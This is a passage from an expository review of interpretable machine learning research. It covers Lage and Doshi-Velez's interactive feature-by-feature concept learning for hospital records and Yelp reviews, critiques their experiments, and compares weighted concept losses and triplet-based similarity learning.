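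The trial is uninformative if the concept's weight is too small to move any patient across the 50% line, because every addition then leaves accuracy unchanged. Lage and Doshi-Velez had this problem when a seed was only weakly related to the outcome, and they excluded several seeds that often caused it. They advise checking that the concepts and seeds are predictive before starting the loop. The method is therefore poorly suited to a concept that matters to the user but is only weakly related to the outcome.

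The acceptance score estimates how likely the user is to say yes. It uses a Gaussian random field. *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty) proposed this model for predicting missing labels. It links similar items and gives higher probability to labels that agree across strong links. Here the items are codes and the labels are the user's answers.

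The similarity between two codes is their Jaccard similarity, which in its simplest form is the number of patients who have both codes divided by the number who have at least one. The researchers reason that doctors use synonymous codes somewhat interchangeably over a patient's history, so such codes should share patients. The measure works less well if two clinics each stick to their own code for the same condition, since few patients would then have both.

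To combine the scores, the algorithm takes the k codes with the highest predictiveness and proposes the one that the user is most likely to accept. Lage and Doshi-Velez set k to 5% of the features, or about 49 of the 989 hospital codes. They chose this value in advance because they had no separate set of concepts to tune it on. The candidates also include a dummy feature that leaves the concept unchanged. If the algorithm selects the dummy, it doesn't ask the user anything.

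A toy example in the paper shows why both scores are needed. Each concept consists of two pairs of features. The features within a pair are strongly correlated, but the two pairs are unrelated, much as type I and type II diabetes affect different patients. Two of the concepts also have similar effects on the outcome.

If the algorithm ranks features by acceptance alone, it finds the seed's partner but then has no basis for choosing among the remaining features. Ranking by predictiveness alone leads it to one member of the second pair, but it then proposes both features of the rival concept, since they would help the prediction in the same way. When it uses both scores, it stops proposing the rival's features after one rejection.

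### The sign of the exponent

The acceptance score, as printed in the paper by Lage and Doshi-Velez, is

score_ij = exp(½ Σ_i′ J(x_i, x_i′) (a_ij − a_i′j)²)

The sum runs over the codes i′ that already have an answer for concept j. J is the Jaccard similarity, and a is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Setting a_ij to 1 gives the score for the chance of acceptance.

In this form, disagreement with similar codes raises the score, so the algorithm would favour codes that resemble those the user has rejected. The formula is almost certainly misprinted, because the surrounding text describes the opposite behaviour. The printed expression also can't be a probability, since it is never below 1. The workshop version has a minus sign in the exponent, and so does the general definition in Zhu (2005), where a set of labels becomes less probable as the weighted disagreement between neighbours grows.

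The workshop formula also divides by a normalising constant Z, which the later paper omits. Restoring the minus sign without also restoring Z isn't enough. With a_ij set to 1, the accepted codes add nothing to the sum (1 − 1 = 0). If Z were the same for every candidate, a code that shared no patients with any earlier code would get the highest possible score, and resembling an accepted code would not raise a candidate's score.

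The model behaves as described if Z adds up the values for "accept" and "reject", so that the two probabilities sum to one. Let S_acc be a code's total similarity to the accepted codes and S_rej its total similarity to the rejected ones. Then

P(accept) = e^(−S_rej/2) / (e^(−S_rej/2) + e^(−S_acc/2)) = σ((S_acc − S_rej)/2)

A code that resembles nothing so far gets 50%. Similarity to accepted codes raises the probability, and similarity to rejected codes lowers it.

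### One round for "anxiety"

The numbers in this example are invented. The list for "anxiety" holds the seed "generalized anxiety" and the sedative clonazepam, which the clinician has accepted. "Other insomnia" counts as rejected because it is the seed for "insomnia". Downstream accuracy is 58.0%, and k is 3.

| Candidate code | Accuracy after trial addition | S_acc | S_rej | P(accept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
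| Trazodone | 59.4% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Major depression | 59.2% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Lorazepam | 59.0% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Alprazolam | 58.7% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Other dyschromia (a skin condition) | 58.0% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The three most predictive codes are trazodone, major depression and lorazepam. Of these, lorazepam is the most likely to be accepted, so the algorithm proposes it. Alprazolam is slightly more likely to be accepted, but it is not among the three most predictive codes. The probabilities are all close to 0.5 because the similarities are small, but only their order matters.

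With the sign as printed, trazodone would score about 1.22 (e^0.2) and lorazepam about 1.05. The algorithm would propose trazodone, an antidepressant that doctors often prescribe for sleep, because it resembles the insomnia code that "anxiety" is supposed to exclude.

If the clinician accepts lorazepam, "anxiety" changes from 0 to 1 for every patient who takes the drug and has no other code on the list. The algorithm then refits f, and the weight of 1.2 may change because the concept now covers more patients. Her answer also affects later proposals. If alprazolam and lorazepam have a similarity of 0.30, accepting lorazepam raises the probability for alprazolam from 0.56 to 0.59, while rejecting it lowers the probability to 0.52.

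### What acceptance guarantees

The constraint holds at every stage of the loop. The seeds satisfy it, accepting a proposal adds a pairing that the user has approved, and rejecting one changes nothing. The clinician could stop after any proposal and know that she had approved every code on the "anxiety" list. The concept also passes the earlier test with "other insomnia", since adding that code to a record can't change "anxiety".

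But the constraint applies only to the codes on the list, so the one-item list she began with already satisfies it. If she also regards panic disorder as a form of anxiety, nothing guarantees that its code will ever be added. Until it is, a patient whose only relevant code is panic disorder gets a 0.

Only the accuracy objective favors a longer list. Suppose patients with panic disorder rarely go on to receive antipsychotics. Adding the code for panic disorder would make predictions worse, so the algorithm is unlikely to propose it, even though the clinician would accept it. The finished list then contains codes that she considers signs of anxiety and that also help predict the outcome, so it describes the kind of anxiety that tends to come before an antipsychotic. If she reads the weight of 1.2 as applying to anxious patients in general, she will overestimate how strongly anxiety predicts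 receiving an antipsychotic.

So the outcome still influences what "anxiety" means, but only by leaving features out. This influence is much weaker than in joint training, where the outcome can also add features that don't belong in the concept. But it is harder to notice, because a clinician reading the list would probably spot an insomnia code, while she would have to remember that a missing code exists to notice its absence.

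Suh, Drucker and colleagues (2019) say in *AnchorViz* that it is unrealistic to ask people for an exhaustive list of items, especially for rare concepts. They use "feature blindness" for cases where a classifier has no feature for part of a concept. Proposals help because recognising a relevant code is easier than recalling one, but people must still recall any code that the algorithm doesn't propose. One remedy would be to finish each concept with a few proposals ranked by acceptance alone.

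The loop also may not find the most accurate model the constraint allows, because it adds one code at a time, never removes any, and stops after a fixed number of proposals.

### Accepting a code that does not belong

The guarantee also depends on the user answering correctly. Lage and Doshi-Velez worry that a user may find a pairing intuitive even though it makes the definition less representative of her own concept. They leave open how often this would happen.

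An interview in the workshop version suggests that it could happen fairly easily. A practicing psychiatrist used the tool to build three concepts and found most of the decisions "almost instantaneous". The exceptions were decisions about codes that were clearly related to a concept but might not be close enough to belong to it, such as group psychotherapy for "anxiety" and type II diabetes for "overweight".

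The "overweight" list ended up with six codes: one for obesity, one for high blood lipids, one for a glucose test, two for type II diabetes and one for the diabetes drug glyburide. Because any one code is enough, the model counts a slim patient with diabetes as overweight. It gave the concept a weight of −0.231. A reader would take that number to be about body weight, but five of the six codes don't record body weight.

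Part of the difficulty is that the question is ambiguous. "Does type II diabetes go with overweight?" can mean that a patient with diabetes is overweight, or that overweight patients often have diabetes. Only the first reading preserves the concept's meaning. Mistakes can also compound, since each accepted code makes similar codes more likely to come up. For example, after the user accepts diabetes, a diabetes drug looks like a natural addition.

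The constraint counts as satisfied throughout, because the user approved each code. Showing her some of the patients a new code would affect might help. If she saw a patient with diabetes and a normal weight, she would probably realize that the code doesn't belong. This would bring back some of the patient labelling that the method was meant to avoid, but only for the doubtful codes.

### How the workshop version differed

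The workshop version allowed more than one seed per concept and learned a count threshold for each concept. A concept was present only if the codes on its list appeared often enough in total. After each acceptance, the algorithm tried every threshold from 1 to 20 and kept the one with the highest downstream accuracy.

The threshold is part of the concept's definition, but the user had no say in choosing it, so the outcome could change the concept's meaning without her approval. If the best threshold for "anxiety" were 5, a patient with a single diagnosis of generalized anxiety would count as not anxious, even if the clinician had approved every code on the list. Lage and Doshi-Velez describe the later rule, which has no thresholds, as a simplification. It also prevents this problem, because the list is then the only part of g that training can change.

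The earlier algorithm also calculated predictiveness differently. It made a copy of the concept for each untried code, added that code to the copy, and fed a weighted mixture of the copies into f. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the prediction error, then shifted weight towards the copies that helped most, and the final weights served as the scores. This required a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no concept rule. The later method of adding each code and measuring accuracy is simpler and tests the concept rule itself, although it still doesn't refit f for each trial.

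### Earlier ways of taking feedback

The idea of having a machine propose features and a person approve them predates this method. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, applied it to photographs of animals and outdoor scenes. Their system looks for a line that separates categories it currently confuses. It then estimates whether people could name the difference, based on the lines they have named before. If that seems likely, it shows the user 45 images ordered from one side of the line to the other. The user either names the property, for example "cloudiness", or rejects it.

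Parikh and Grauman's pairing of a predictive score with a guess about the user's response is very close to what Lage and Doshi-Velez do. It produced more named attributes and higher accuracy than a system based only on how well a line separates the categories. But Parikh and Grauman's system selects the property and the user then names it, while a clinician using Lage and Doshi-Velez's method starts with her own concept. Parikh and Grauman's user accepts or rejects the dividing line as a whole and can't correct what it responds to. Their approach also relies on images that people can take in at a glance, unlike patient records.

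Topic models sort the words in a collection of documents into topics, and a user can steer a topic by choosing its anchor, a word with a non-zero probability in that topic only. Lund and colleagues' system then recomputes all the topics from the anchors and from how often words occur together. The user doesn't approve the other words in the topic. If she anchors a topic with "anxiety", words about sleep may well come with it, and she can remove them only by changing the anchors.

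Lund and colleagues gave five students 40 minutes to edit anchors so that the topics would better predict the ratings in product reviews. On average, accuracy improved by 5.31% on the data they could monitor and by 2.31% on new data. The students' task was to raise accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether people can use anchors to make a topic mean what they intend.

The most direct form of feedback is the user's own labels for particular patients. These labels limit the form of the concept less, since she can account for exceptions and combinations of codes. But she has to review a chart for every label, and the resulting classifier may rely on a code that just happens to accompany anxiety in the patients she labelled.

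In health records, even concepts defined by examples can start from feature rules, because good examples are hard to find. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) uses TCAV, which defines a concept by contrasting a set of examples with a set of controls. The researchers found it difficult to separate real patients into clinical concepts, so they selected the examples with simple rules based on one or more features.

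The main evidence that feature labels are quicker to give than instance labels comes from text classification. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) asked eight people to judge words and documents for five classification problems, such as telling baseball posts from hockey posts. On average, people took 2.82 seconds to judge a word or phrase and 14.31 seconds to judge a document. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) built an annotation tool that accepts both feature and document labels.

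Participants found labelling features harder than labelling documents, even though it was faster. On a scale where 5 meant very easy, they rated features 3.8 and documents 4.2. They found 65% of the 20 most informative features for each problem, and 58% of the features they marked were among those 20. One participant passed over "ct" because she didn't realise it stood for cents until she read the documents. A clinician could misjudge an unfamiliar billing code in the same way.

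Raghavan and colleagues also asked a different question. Their participants judged whether a word would help tell two classes apart, which concerns prediction, whereas Lage and Doshi-Velez need to know whether a feature belongs to a concept. The answers can differ, as "other insomnia" shows. The timings are still a rough guide to the effort. At 2.82 seconds each, ten proposals would take about half a minute, and a clinician could judge all 989 codes for one concept in about 46 minutes. If the concept is important enough, she could go through every code herself to make the list complete.

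## How well the feature-by-feature method worked

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the loop mainly with a simulated user, a program that holds a fixed list of features for each concept. It accepts proposed features that are on the list and rejects the rest. This let them repeat the experiment many times and compare the learned concepts with a known answer.

### The two tasks

One task used the hospital records, and the other used restaurant reviews from the website Yelp. For each of 7,496 restaurants, the model received how often each of 1,228 words appeared in its reviews and predicted whether the average rating was good (four stars or more) or bad (two or fewer). Both datasets had equal numbers of each outcome, so guessing would be right half the time.

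Neither dataset came with concepts, so Lage wrote the lists by hand, with advice from a psychiatrist on the medical ones. The Yelp concepts were "mention of service" (23 words, such as "waiter"), "positive ambiance" (16, such as "cozy") and "positive food texture" (9, such as "crispy"). The hospital concepts were anxiety (11 codes), addiction (13), hospital or emergency visits (19) and female gender (70). The researchers had removed the recorded gender from the data, so the model had to infer it from codes such as those for pregnancy care.

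Each run began with one seed per concept, chosen at random from a shortlist that the researchers had screened for predictiveness. There were 25 sets of seeds. With 10 proposals per concept, a finished list could hold at most 11 features including the seed, just enough to complete "anxiety" but far too few for "female".

Two of the comparison methods also learned concepts from the simulated user. In active learning, the user labelled whole restaurants or patients, and a sparse logistic regression (one with few non-zero weights) learned each concept from those labels. In the topic model of Lund and colleagues, the user accepted or rejected anchor words. The other three methods predicted the outcome without concepts. Of these three, the sparse regression could use only about as many words or codes as there were concepts, and the neural network had one hidden unit per concept.

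| Method | Yelp, downstream accuracy | Yelp, concept accuracy | Hospital, downstream accuracy | Hospital, concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-by-feature method | 0.780 | 0.707 | 0.606 | 0.778 |
| Active learning | 0.753 | 0.612 | 0.581 | 0.598 |
| Topic model | 0.811 | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.648 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 0.696 | – | 0.588 | – |
| Neural network | 0.909 | – | 0.635 | – |
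| Random forest | 0.935 | – | 0.670 | – |

The method had the best concept accuracy on both tasks, by about 10 percentage points on Yelp and 13 on the hospital data. It predicted restaurant ratings less well than the topic model, and much less well than the random forest. No method predicted antipsychotic prescriptions well.

The small differences in the hospital column don't mean much. The published standard errors there, all 0.003 or less, measure only variation between runs. The sparse regression has a standard error of zero, so the runs almost certainly shared one test set. That set held at most about 1,960 patients, which by itself makes each accuracy uncertain by about one percentage point. The method and the topic model are effectively tied, and even the lead over sparse regression is doubtful.

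### How fair the comparisons were

The active learning baseline started from a poor set of labels, with every record that contained the seed marked positive and only one negative example. It then selected the records whose labels would most improve downstream accuracy, which aren't necessarily the ones that reveal most about the concept. Ten well-chosen labels might have done better. But the comparison favoured active learning in one respect, because it counted interactions rather than time, and judging a patient's whole record takes much longer than judging a code.

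Both competing concept-learning methods passed probabilities to f, while the feature-by-feature method passed only zeros and ones. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that using probabilities helped the competing methods' predictions.

The sparse regression was a weak baseline because it rated restaurants from only about three words. *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, the workshop version, includes a regression with about as many inputs as the user had interactions. With 27 words it scored 0.764 on Yelp, against 0.756 for that version of the method. With 61 codes it scored 0.641 on the hospital data, against 0.604. Using concepts didn't improve prediction over this larger regression, so the argument for the method has to rest on the concepts themselves.

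### What concept accuracy measures here

Lage and Doshi-Velez don't specify how they turned the hand-written lists into a reference label for each patient. The natural way is to apply the model's own rule to the full list, so that a patient has the concept if any code on the list appears in their record.

If so, the learned concept can make only one kind of mistake. The simulated user accepts nothing from outside the full list, so the learned list L is always part of the full list R. Any patient with a code in L also has a code in R. The model can miss cases, but it can't raise a false alarm, and

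concept accuracy = 1 − P(some code in R is present, but none in L)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have at least one code from the full "anxiety" list, and the seed alone finds 150 of them. The model misses 250 patients, so concept accuracy is 75%. If the accepted codes raise the number found to 300, concept accuracy rises to 90%. A useless concept that was never present would still score 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

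Concept accuracy here measures how much of the researcher's list the loop covered, weighted by how many patients each code adds. The score of 0.778 on the hospital data means that the model missed a concept in about 22% of all patient-concept pairs. The share of true cases it missed must be higher, but calculating it requires knowing how common each concept is. Coverage grew during the loop, and on the hospital data the number of positive concept labels more than doubled from what the seeds alone gave.

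The competing methods could make both kinds of mistake. The topic model had "vegas" among its top words for food texture, and active learning had "macdonalds". The feature-by-feature method couldn't have learned either word, because the experiment assumed a user who blocks every wrong feature. Part of the method's lead therefore comes from that assumption.

But a concept can still be bad even if every word on its list belongs there. Lage and Doshi-Velez print the lists from the Yelp run with the highest concept accuracy. "Positive food texture" consists of "juicy", "moist" and "creamy", which is reasonable, but "Mention of service" contains only "reservation". A restaurant whose customers all complain about the waiters would count as one where nobody mentions service, so someone who trusted the concept's name would badly misread its weight.

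The same rule also gives a woman the reference label "not female" if her record has none of the 70 codes for the "female" concept, and the model gets credit for agreeing. For this concept alone, the researchers could have checked the list of codes against an outside source, because the hospital had recorded gender.

### Different figures in the two versions

In the workshop version, concept accuracy was 0.806 on Yelp and 0.811 on the hospital data, both higher than in the later paper. Downstream accuracy was 0.756 and 0.604. The hospital figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier experiment had seven concepts, including insomnia, older age and overweight, which the later one left out. The Yelp lists were the same in both versions, so the drop from 0.806 to 0.707 must come from changes to the scoring or to the algorithm, such as the removal of learned thresholds. Lage and Doshi-Velez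 don't explain the drop. The method had the highest concept accuracy in both versions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single figure.

### Why the loop uses both scores

The earlier toy example, in which each concept has two correlated pairs of features, shows most clearly why the algorithm needs both scores. One feature is the seed, and the algorithm has four proposals to find the other three, so it can make one wrong proposal and still find them all.

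The method found all the right features when it used both scores, reaching a concept accuracy of 0.994 and a downstream accuracy of 0.990. With predictiveness alone, the accuracies were 0.978 and 0.966. That version used two proposals on the rival concept and had none left for the seed's own partner, but missing the partner reduced accuracy only slightly because the partner mostly appears in the same cases as the seed. With acceptance alone, the accuracies fell to 0.892 and 0.858 because the method often missed the other pair and every case that only that pair would have revealed.

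The researchers built this example to have exactly these traps. On real data the differences were much smaller, as the workshop version's figures show:

| How proposals enter the list | Yelp, downstream | Yelp, concept | Yelp, words used | Hospital, downstream | Hospital, concept | Hospital, codes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by predictiveness only | 0.750 | 0.775 | 4.9 | 0.606 | 0.807 | 13.9 |
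| Ranked by acceptance only | 0.747 | 0.813 | 9.7 | 0.601 | 0.812 | 36.8 |
| Both scores | 0.756 | 0.806 | 8.1 | 0.604 | 0.811 | 27.0 |
| Every proposal accepted | 0.854 | 0.759 | 33.4 | 0.648 | 0.634 | 77.0 |

Using both scores improved downstream accuracy on Yelp by less than one percentage point, and acceptance alone had slightly higher concept accuracy. The later paper reports a clearer advantage for combining them, with acceptance alone adding the most features but having lower concept accuracy than the combined method. This is possible because codes that often occur together mostly describe the same patients, so adding the second code finds few new cases.

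The choice of score matters more for the user's patience, since a person who had to reject almost every proposal might well give up. Three of the Yelp words are seeds, so ranking by predictiveness got only about 2 of 30 possible proposals accepted. Using both scores got about 5 accepted.

The last row of the table shows the results without the user's veto and with everything else unchanged. Downstream accuracy rises by about 10 percentage points on Yelp and 4 on the hospital data, where it exceeds the neural network's 0.633. Concept accuracy falls by 5 points on Yelp and 18 on the hospital data. This comparison is the most direct measurement of the intuitiveness constraint's effect in either paper, because the form of the model stays the same.

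### Writing the lists by hand

A clinician could also skip the algorithm and write each list from memory. To simulate this, Lage and Doshi-Velez drew features at random from the hand-written lists and measured downstream accuracy as the lists grew.

On the hospital data, some concepts needed about 50 random codes to match what the method achieved with one seed and ten proposals. But only the "female" list is that long. The other three have 19 codes or fewer, so they were already complete before reaching 50. In the workshop version, random selection matched the method after only 4 codes per concept on the hospital data and 5 words on Yelp. These results differ so much that it is hard to say how much work the method saves. Random draws also don't imitate a clinician well, since a clinician would probably think of the common codes first.

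In the later paper's Yelp results, random selection never caught up, however many words it added. The researchers infer that some words belong to a concept but make the prediction worse. A possible reason is that each concept has only one weight. "Manager" and "reservation" are both on the service list, but customers may mention a manager when they complain and a reservation when they visit a better restaurant. Using one weight for both words would blur that difference.

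This matters for alignment because the full list defines the simulated user's concept. If the reference labels come from that list, adding every word would give 100% concept accuracy but worse predictions than the incomplete lists. The method did better on Yelp partly by leaving out words the user would have accepted.

### The psychiatrist's session

The only real user in either paper is the psychiatrist in the workshop version. The session took place over Zoom using a command-line tool and covered ten proposals for each of three concepts. Most decisions were instant. The exceptions were the borderline codes described earlier, such as type II diabetes for "overweight".

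Judging by the finished lists, the psychiatrist accepted ten codes: one for insomnia, four for anxiety and five for overweight. Many of the proposals for insomnia were irrelevant, including a skin condition, but the psychiatrist had expected the system to explore and didn't mind. Other proposals followed sensibly from earlier answers. For example, the system suggested lorazepam after the psychiatrist accepted clonazepam, a related sedative.

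It also suggested pravastatin, a cholesterol drug, after the psychiatrist had accepted high blood lipids as a sign of being overweight. The finished list includes a diabetes drug but not pravastatin, so the psychiatrist apparently accepted both the condition and its drug for diabetes, but only the condition for high blood lipids. Real users may apply different standards from one code to the next, which a simulated user never does.

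The workshop version also contains the simulated user's lists for the same three concepts. These lists include all five codes that the psychiatrist accepted for insomnia and anxiety, but none of the five accepted for overweight, so a simulated user would have rejected every code that the psychiatrist added to that concept. The simulated list for overweight has codes for obesity, weight gain and nutrition counselling, but none for diabetes or blood lipids.

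One of these two lists must be a poor guide to what the psychiatrist means by "overweight", and the session didn't establish which. If the hand-written list is right, the learned concept produces many false positives, which the simulation could not have shown.

### What real users have tested

The simulated user is also idealised in other ways. It never misreads a code or changes its mind. Its concept has exactly the form that g can express, with none of the exceptions a clinician might make.

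Earlier research on feature labelling suggests that real people's answers would be less useful than ideal ones. In *End-User Feature Labeling* (2013), Das, Moore and colleagues asked 43 people without a background in machine learning to highlight words that would help sort messages into four topics. Their labels improved the classifiers, but not as much as ideal labels chosen by a program did. In some cases, the gap in F1, averaged over the topics, was as large as about 10%. The researchers concluded that tests under ideal conditions had been too optimistic.

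Experience with machine learning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019), 25 people with machine-learning training each decided whether to keep or remove 56 words in a model that classified film reviews. They could see how each choice would affect the model's score. The average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the data used to calculate that score, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on new data. In a separate experiment with 100 crowdworkers, the displayed score influenced people's decisions, but the emotional strength of the word influenced them more. A tool that has users decide whether a code belongs to "anxiety" should therefore probably hide the effect on accuracy until they have answered.

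Both studies, like the timing study of feature labels, examined prediction rather than a person's own concepts, so their results are only indirect evidence about the accept-or-reject loop.

Lage and Doshi-Velez say that they did not test the method extensively with users, and no later study appears to have done so. Researchers have since tested other kinds of feedback on concepts:

- In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants corrected concept values for individual cases, as they did in the study by Bogani and colleagues. They made fewer corrections as they became familiar with the model.
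- *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science students marked whole concepts as spurious. They could discard a concept but not edit its definition.
- Li, Lefebvre and colleagues, in *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration* (2025), a paper that Lage and Doshi-Velez co-wrote, studied which facts about themselves people would give to a model. In the second of its two studies, most of the 58 participants preferred a computer's choice of questions to their own, even though they felt confident in their own.

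None of these studies asked people to define a concept one feature at a time. A direct test would have several clinicians each use the loop to define "anxiety" and then label new patients by their own judgement. Comparing each clinician's labels with their learned concept would show both false alarms and misses, and comparing the clinicians with one another would show how much their concepts of anxiety differ.

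## Alignment as a weighted term in the training loss

The intuitiveness constraint forbids adding "other insomnia" to "anxiety", while a weighted loss only puts a price on it, which a large enough gain in accuracy can pay. The usual form is the loss from joint training:

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

L_Y is the label loss and L_C is the concept loss, measured here against one clinician's own labels.

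### What λ allows

Suppose training can reach two solutions. Solution A has a label loss of 0.30 and a concept loss of 0.20. Solution B, whose "anxiety" also responds to insomnia, has a label loss of 0.20 and a concept loss of 0.35. The totals are

A: 0.30 + 0.20λ

B: 0.20 + 0.35λ

A has the lower total only if 0.15λ is more than 0.10, so λ must exceed about 0.67. The totals are 0.40 for A and 0.375 for B at λ = 0.5, and 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B at λ = 1.

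Suppose that insomnia predicts prescriptions better in another hospital, so that B's label loss there is 0.10. At λ = 1, B's total falls to 0.45 and training selects B, although its "anxiety" is no closer to the clinician's than before. A constraint that capped the concept loss at 0.25 would reject B in both hospitals. Raising λ to 2 would also keep A's total below B's, because a label loss can't fall below zero. But small departures from the clinician's concept could still lower the total loss. At λ = 2, an increase of 0.01 in the concept loss adds only 0.02 to the total, which a slight improvement in prediction can offset.

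A constraint can also produce compromises that no value of λ can. Suppose another solution, C, has a label loss of 0.26 and a concept loss of 0.28. C has a lower total loss than A only if λ is below 0.5, and a lower total loss than B only if λ is above about 0.86, so no λ makes C's total the lowest. A developer who capped the concept loss at 0.30 would get C, because it has the lower label loss of the two solutions that meet the cap.

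The value of λ is hard to interpret without the exact loss formula. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) sums the concept losses, while *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) averages them. For the 112 attributes of the bird data, λ = 1 in the first version is equivalent to λ = 112 in the second. An average can also hide a high loss on one concept. If three concepts have a loss of 0.05 and "anxiety" has a loss of 0.65, the average is 0.20, the same as in solution A. Lage and Doshi-Velez's constraint applies to each pairing separately, so doing well on "insomnia" can't make up for doing badly on "anxiety".

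λ matters only where the two losses compete, and sometimes they don't. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*, trained image classifiers with λ = 0.4 and two concept terms. One term ties each unit to a single phrase from written descriptions of the images, such as "orange beak". The other places the unit's output near that phrase in a shared space. On the bird photographs, downstream accuracy was 73.3% with the label loss alone and 80.1% with both concept terms. The share of units that responded to the right part of the bird also rose, from 78.8% with the first term alone to 84.1% with both. The descriptions probably helped because they held information about the images that the species labels did not.

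### Learning from similarity judgements

The concept loss needs someone to say whether each concept applies. A triplet judgement only requires a person to say which of two items is more like a third. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses such judgements in the loss of an image classifier. The classifier was meant to help people decide about a new image by showing them similar training images, but a network trained only on labels may treat two images as close neighbours when people see no resemblance.

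In each triplet, x^r is the reference image, x⁺ is the one that a person judged closer to it, and x⁻ is the other. The loss is

λ · Σ −log p(y | x) + (1 − λ) · Σ max(d(x^r, x⁺) − d(x^r, x⁻) + 1, 0)

The first sum is cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicting labels. In the second, d is the distance between two images in the network's internal representation. A triplet adds nothing to the loss once x⁺ is closer than x⁻ by at least 1. If the distance is 2.0 to x⁺ and 2.4 to x⁻, the order is right but the margin is too small, so the triplet adds 0.6. If the distance to x⁻ is instead 1.5, the order is wrong and the triplet adds 1.5.

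Here λ weights the label loss, so a higher value puts less weight on alignment, the reverse of the joint loss above. The researchers mostly used 0.5. Their representation is a list of 50 or 512 unnamed numbers, so the method aligns which cases the network represents as similar but doesn't give it named concepts that a user could read.

Some judgements contradict the class labels, as when a person finds that a moth looks more like a certain butterfly than like another moth. Liu and colleagues trained one version of the model without these triplets, which made up 15.75% of the judgements on butterflies and moths and 20.69% of those on chest x-rays. Filtering made the model worse at predicting people's judgements, and with 50 dimensions its accuracy on new butterfly and moth triplets fell from 76.2% to 70.7%. But in simulations filtering usually led to better decisions, and the researchers chose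 a filtered model for the butterfly study. Filtering is a second way to trade alignment for classification accuracy, which the value of λ doesn't reflect.

### When human similarity does not fit the task

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on 2,000 drawings of two invented insect species. Head size and body size determine the species, while tail length and tail texture are irrelevant. A simulated human judged similarity by a weighted distance over these four features, and the researchers changed the weights to control how well its judgements fitted the task. To measure the fit, they assigned each insect the species of its nearest neighbour by that distance and calculated how often this was correct. A simulated human who looked only at tails scored 50%, no better than guessing.

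They generated 40,000 triplets for each setting. They then gave the simulated human the nearest example from each species and recorded how often it chose the right one.

| Fit between human similarity and task | Label loss only | Triplet loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3% | 56.8% | 75.9% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 77.5% | 90.1% |
| 83% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 92.8% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 86.8% | 94.9% |
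| 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

Adding the triplets hardly helped when the fit was 50% or 80%, because the simulated human's sense of similarity was of little use for telling the species apart. The combined model had still learned that sense, since the simulated human found its examples more similar to the test image in about nine comparisons out of ten.

Changing λ made almost no difference. With λ at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the model classified at least 99.5% of the insects correctly and agreed with at least 97% of the triplets. A network trained on labels alone agreed with 67.3% of the triplets. The representation could encode both kinds of information, so reducing one loss did not require increasing the other.

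A control experiment tested whether filtered triplets are just class labels in another form. The researchers trained one model on triplets derived from the labels, without human similarity judgements, and another on triplets whose two candidates belonged to the same species, which can't reveal the label. With a fit of 92%, the simulated human was right 72.3% of the time with the first model and 96.0% with the second. The benefit therefore came from the similarity judgements.

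### Butterflies, moths and pneumonia

In the human studies, 80 crowdworkers judged 4,000 triplets of butterfly and moth photographs, and 100 crowdworkers judged 2,000 triplets of chest x-rays. Other crowdworkers (30 per condition in the butterfly study) then classified new images. They saw one example from each class beside each image, but not the model's prediction. The table gives their accuracy.

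| How the examples were chosen | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, using both losses | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest, using the label loss only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |

The network trained on labels alone classified over 97% of the images correctly in both tasks. But its nearest neighbours helped people no more than random examples did on the x-rays, and much less on the butterflies and moths.

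In another condition, participants saw the nearest example from the class the model predicted and the furthest example from the other class. This steers people towards the model's answer, and Liu and colleagues used it only to test the representation. On butterflies and moths, participants' accuracy was 97.8% when the model was trained with both losses and 79.5% when it was trained with the label loss alone. On x-rays, the figures were 90.0% and 77.0%.

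The direct evidence of alignment is much weaker than these gains suggest. When people saw the two models' nearest examples from the same class, they judged the combined model's example more similar in only 53.2% of butterfly and moth comparisons and 51.6% of x-ray comparisons. The x-ray result is indistinguishable from chance. The paper also reports two different accuracies for the best combined x-ray model on new triplets, 72.2% in the text and 60.2% in the table. The table gives 58.8% for the model trained on labels alone. If the table is right, the combined model had learned very little about how people compare x-rays, and the gain of 15 percentage points needs another explanation.

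The butterfly study also shows how far a simulated user can mislead. Before recruiting participants, the researchers simulated them with a model trained only on triplets. The model scored 87.5% with examples from each of the two networks they later compared, but real people scored 95.3% with examples from one and 60.5% with examples from the other.

### Pooled judgements and one person

The model trained on all the triplets for a task together, so it did not learn any particular person's sense of similarity. The people who later used it had not supplied the judgements, and their good results suggest that laypeople largely agree about which butterflies look alike. The results provide little evidence about how well the model would work for a radiologist, because the x-ray judgements came from people without medical training who had only read basic instructions.

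Pooling doesn't produce a compromise between people who disagree. Suppose 100 people judge the same triplet, and 60 choose the first candidate and 40 the second. If δ is the distance to the first candidate minus the distance to the second, their judgements add

60 · max(δ + 1, 0) + 40 · max(1 − δ, 0)

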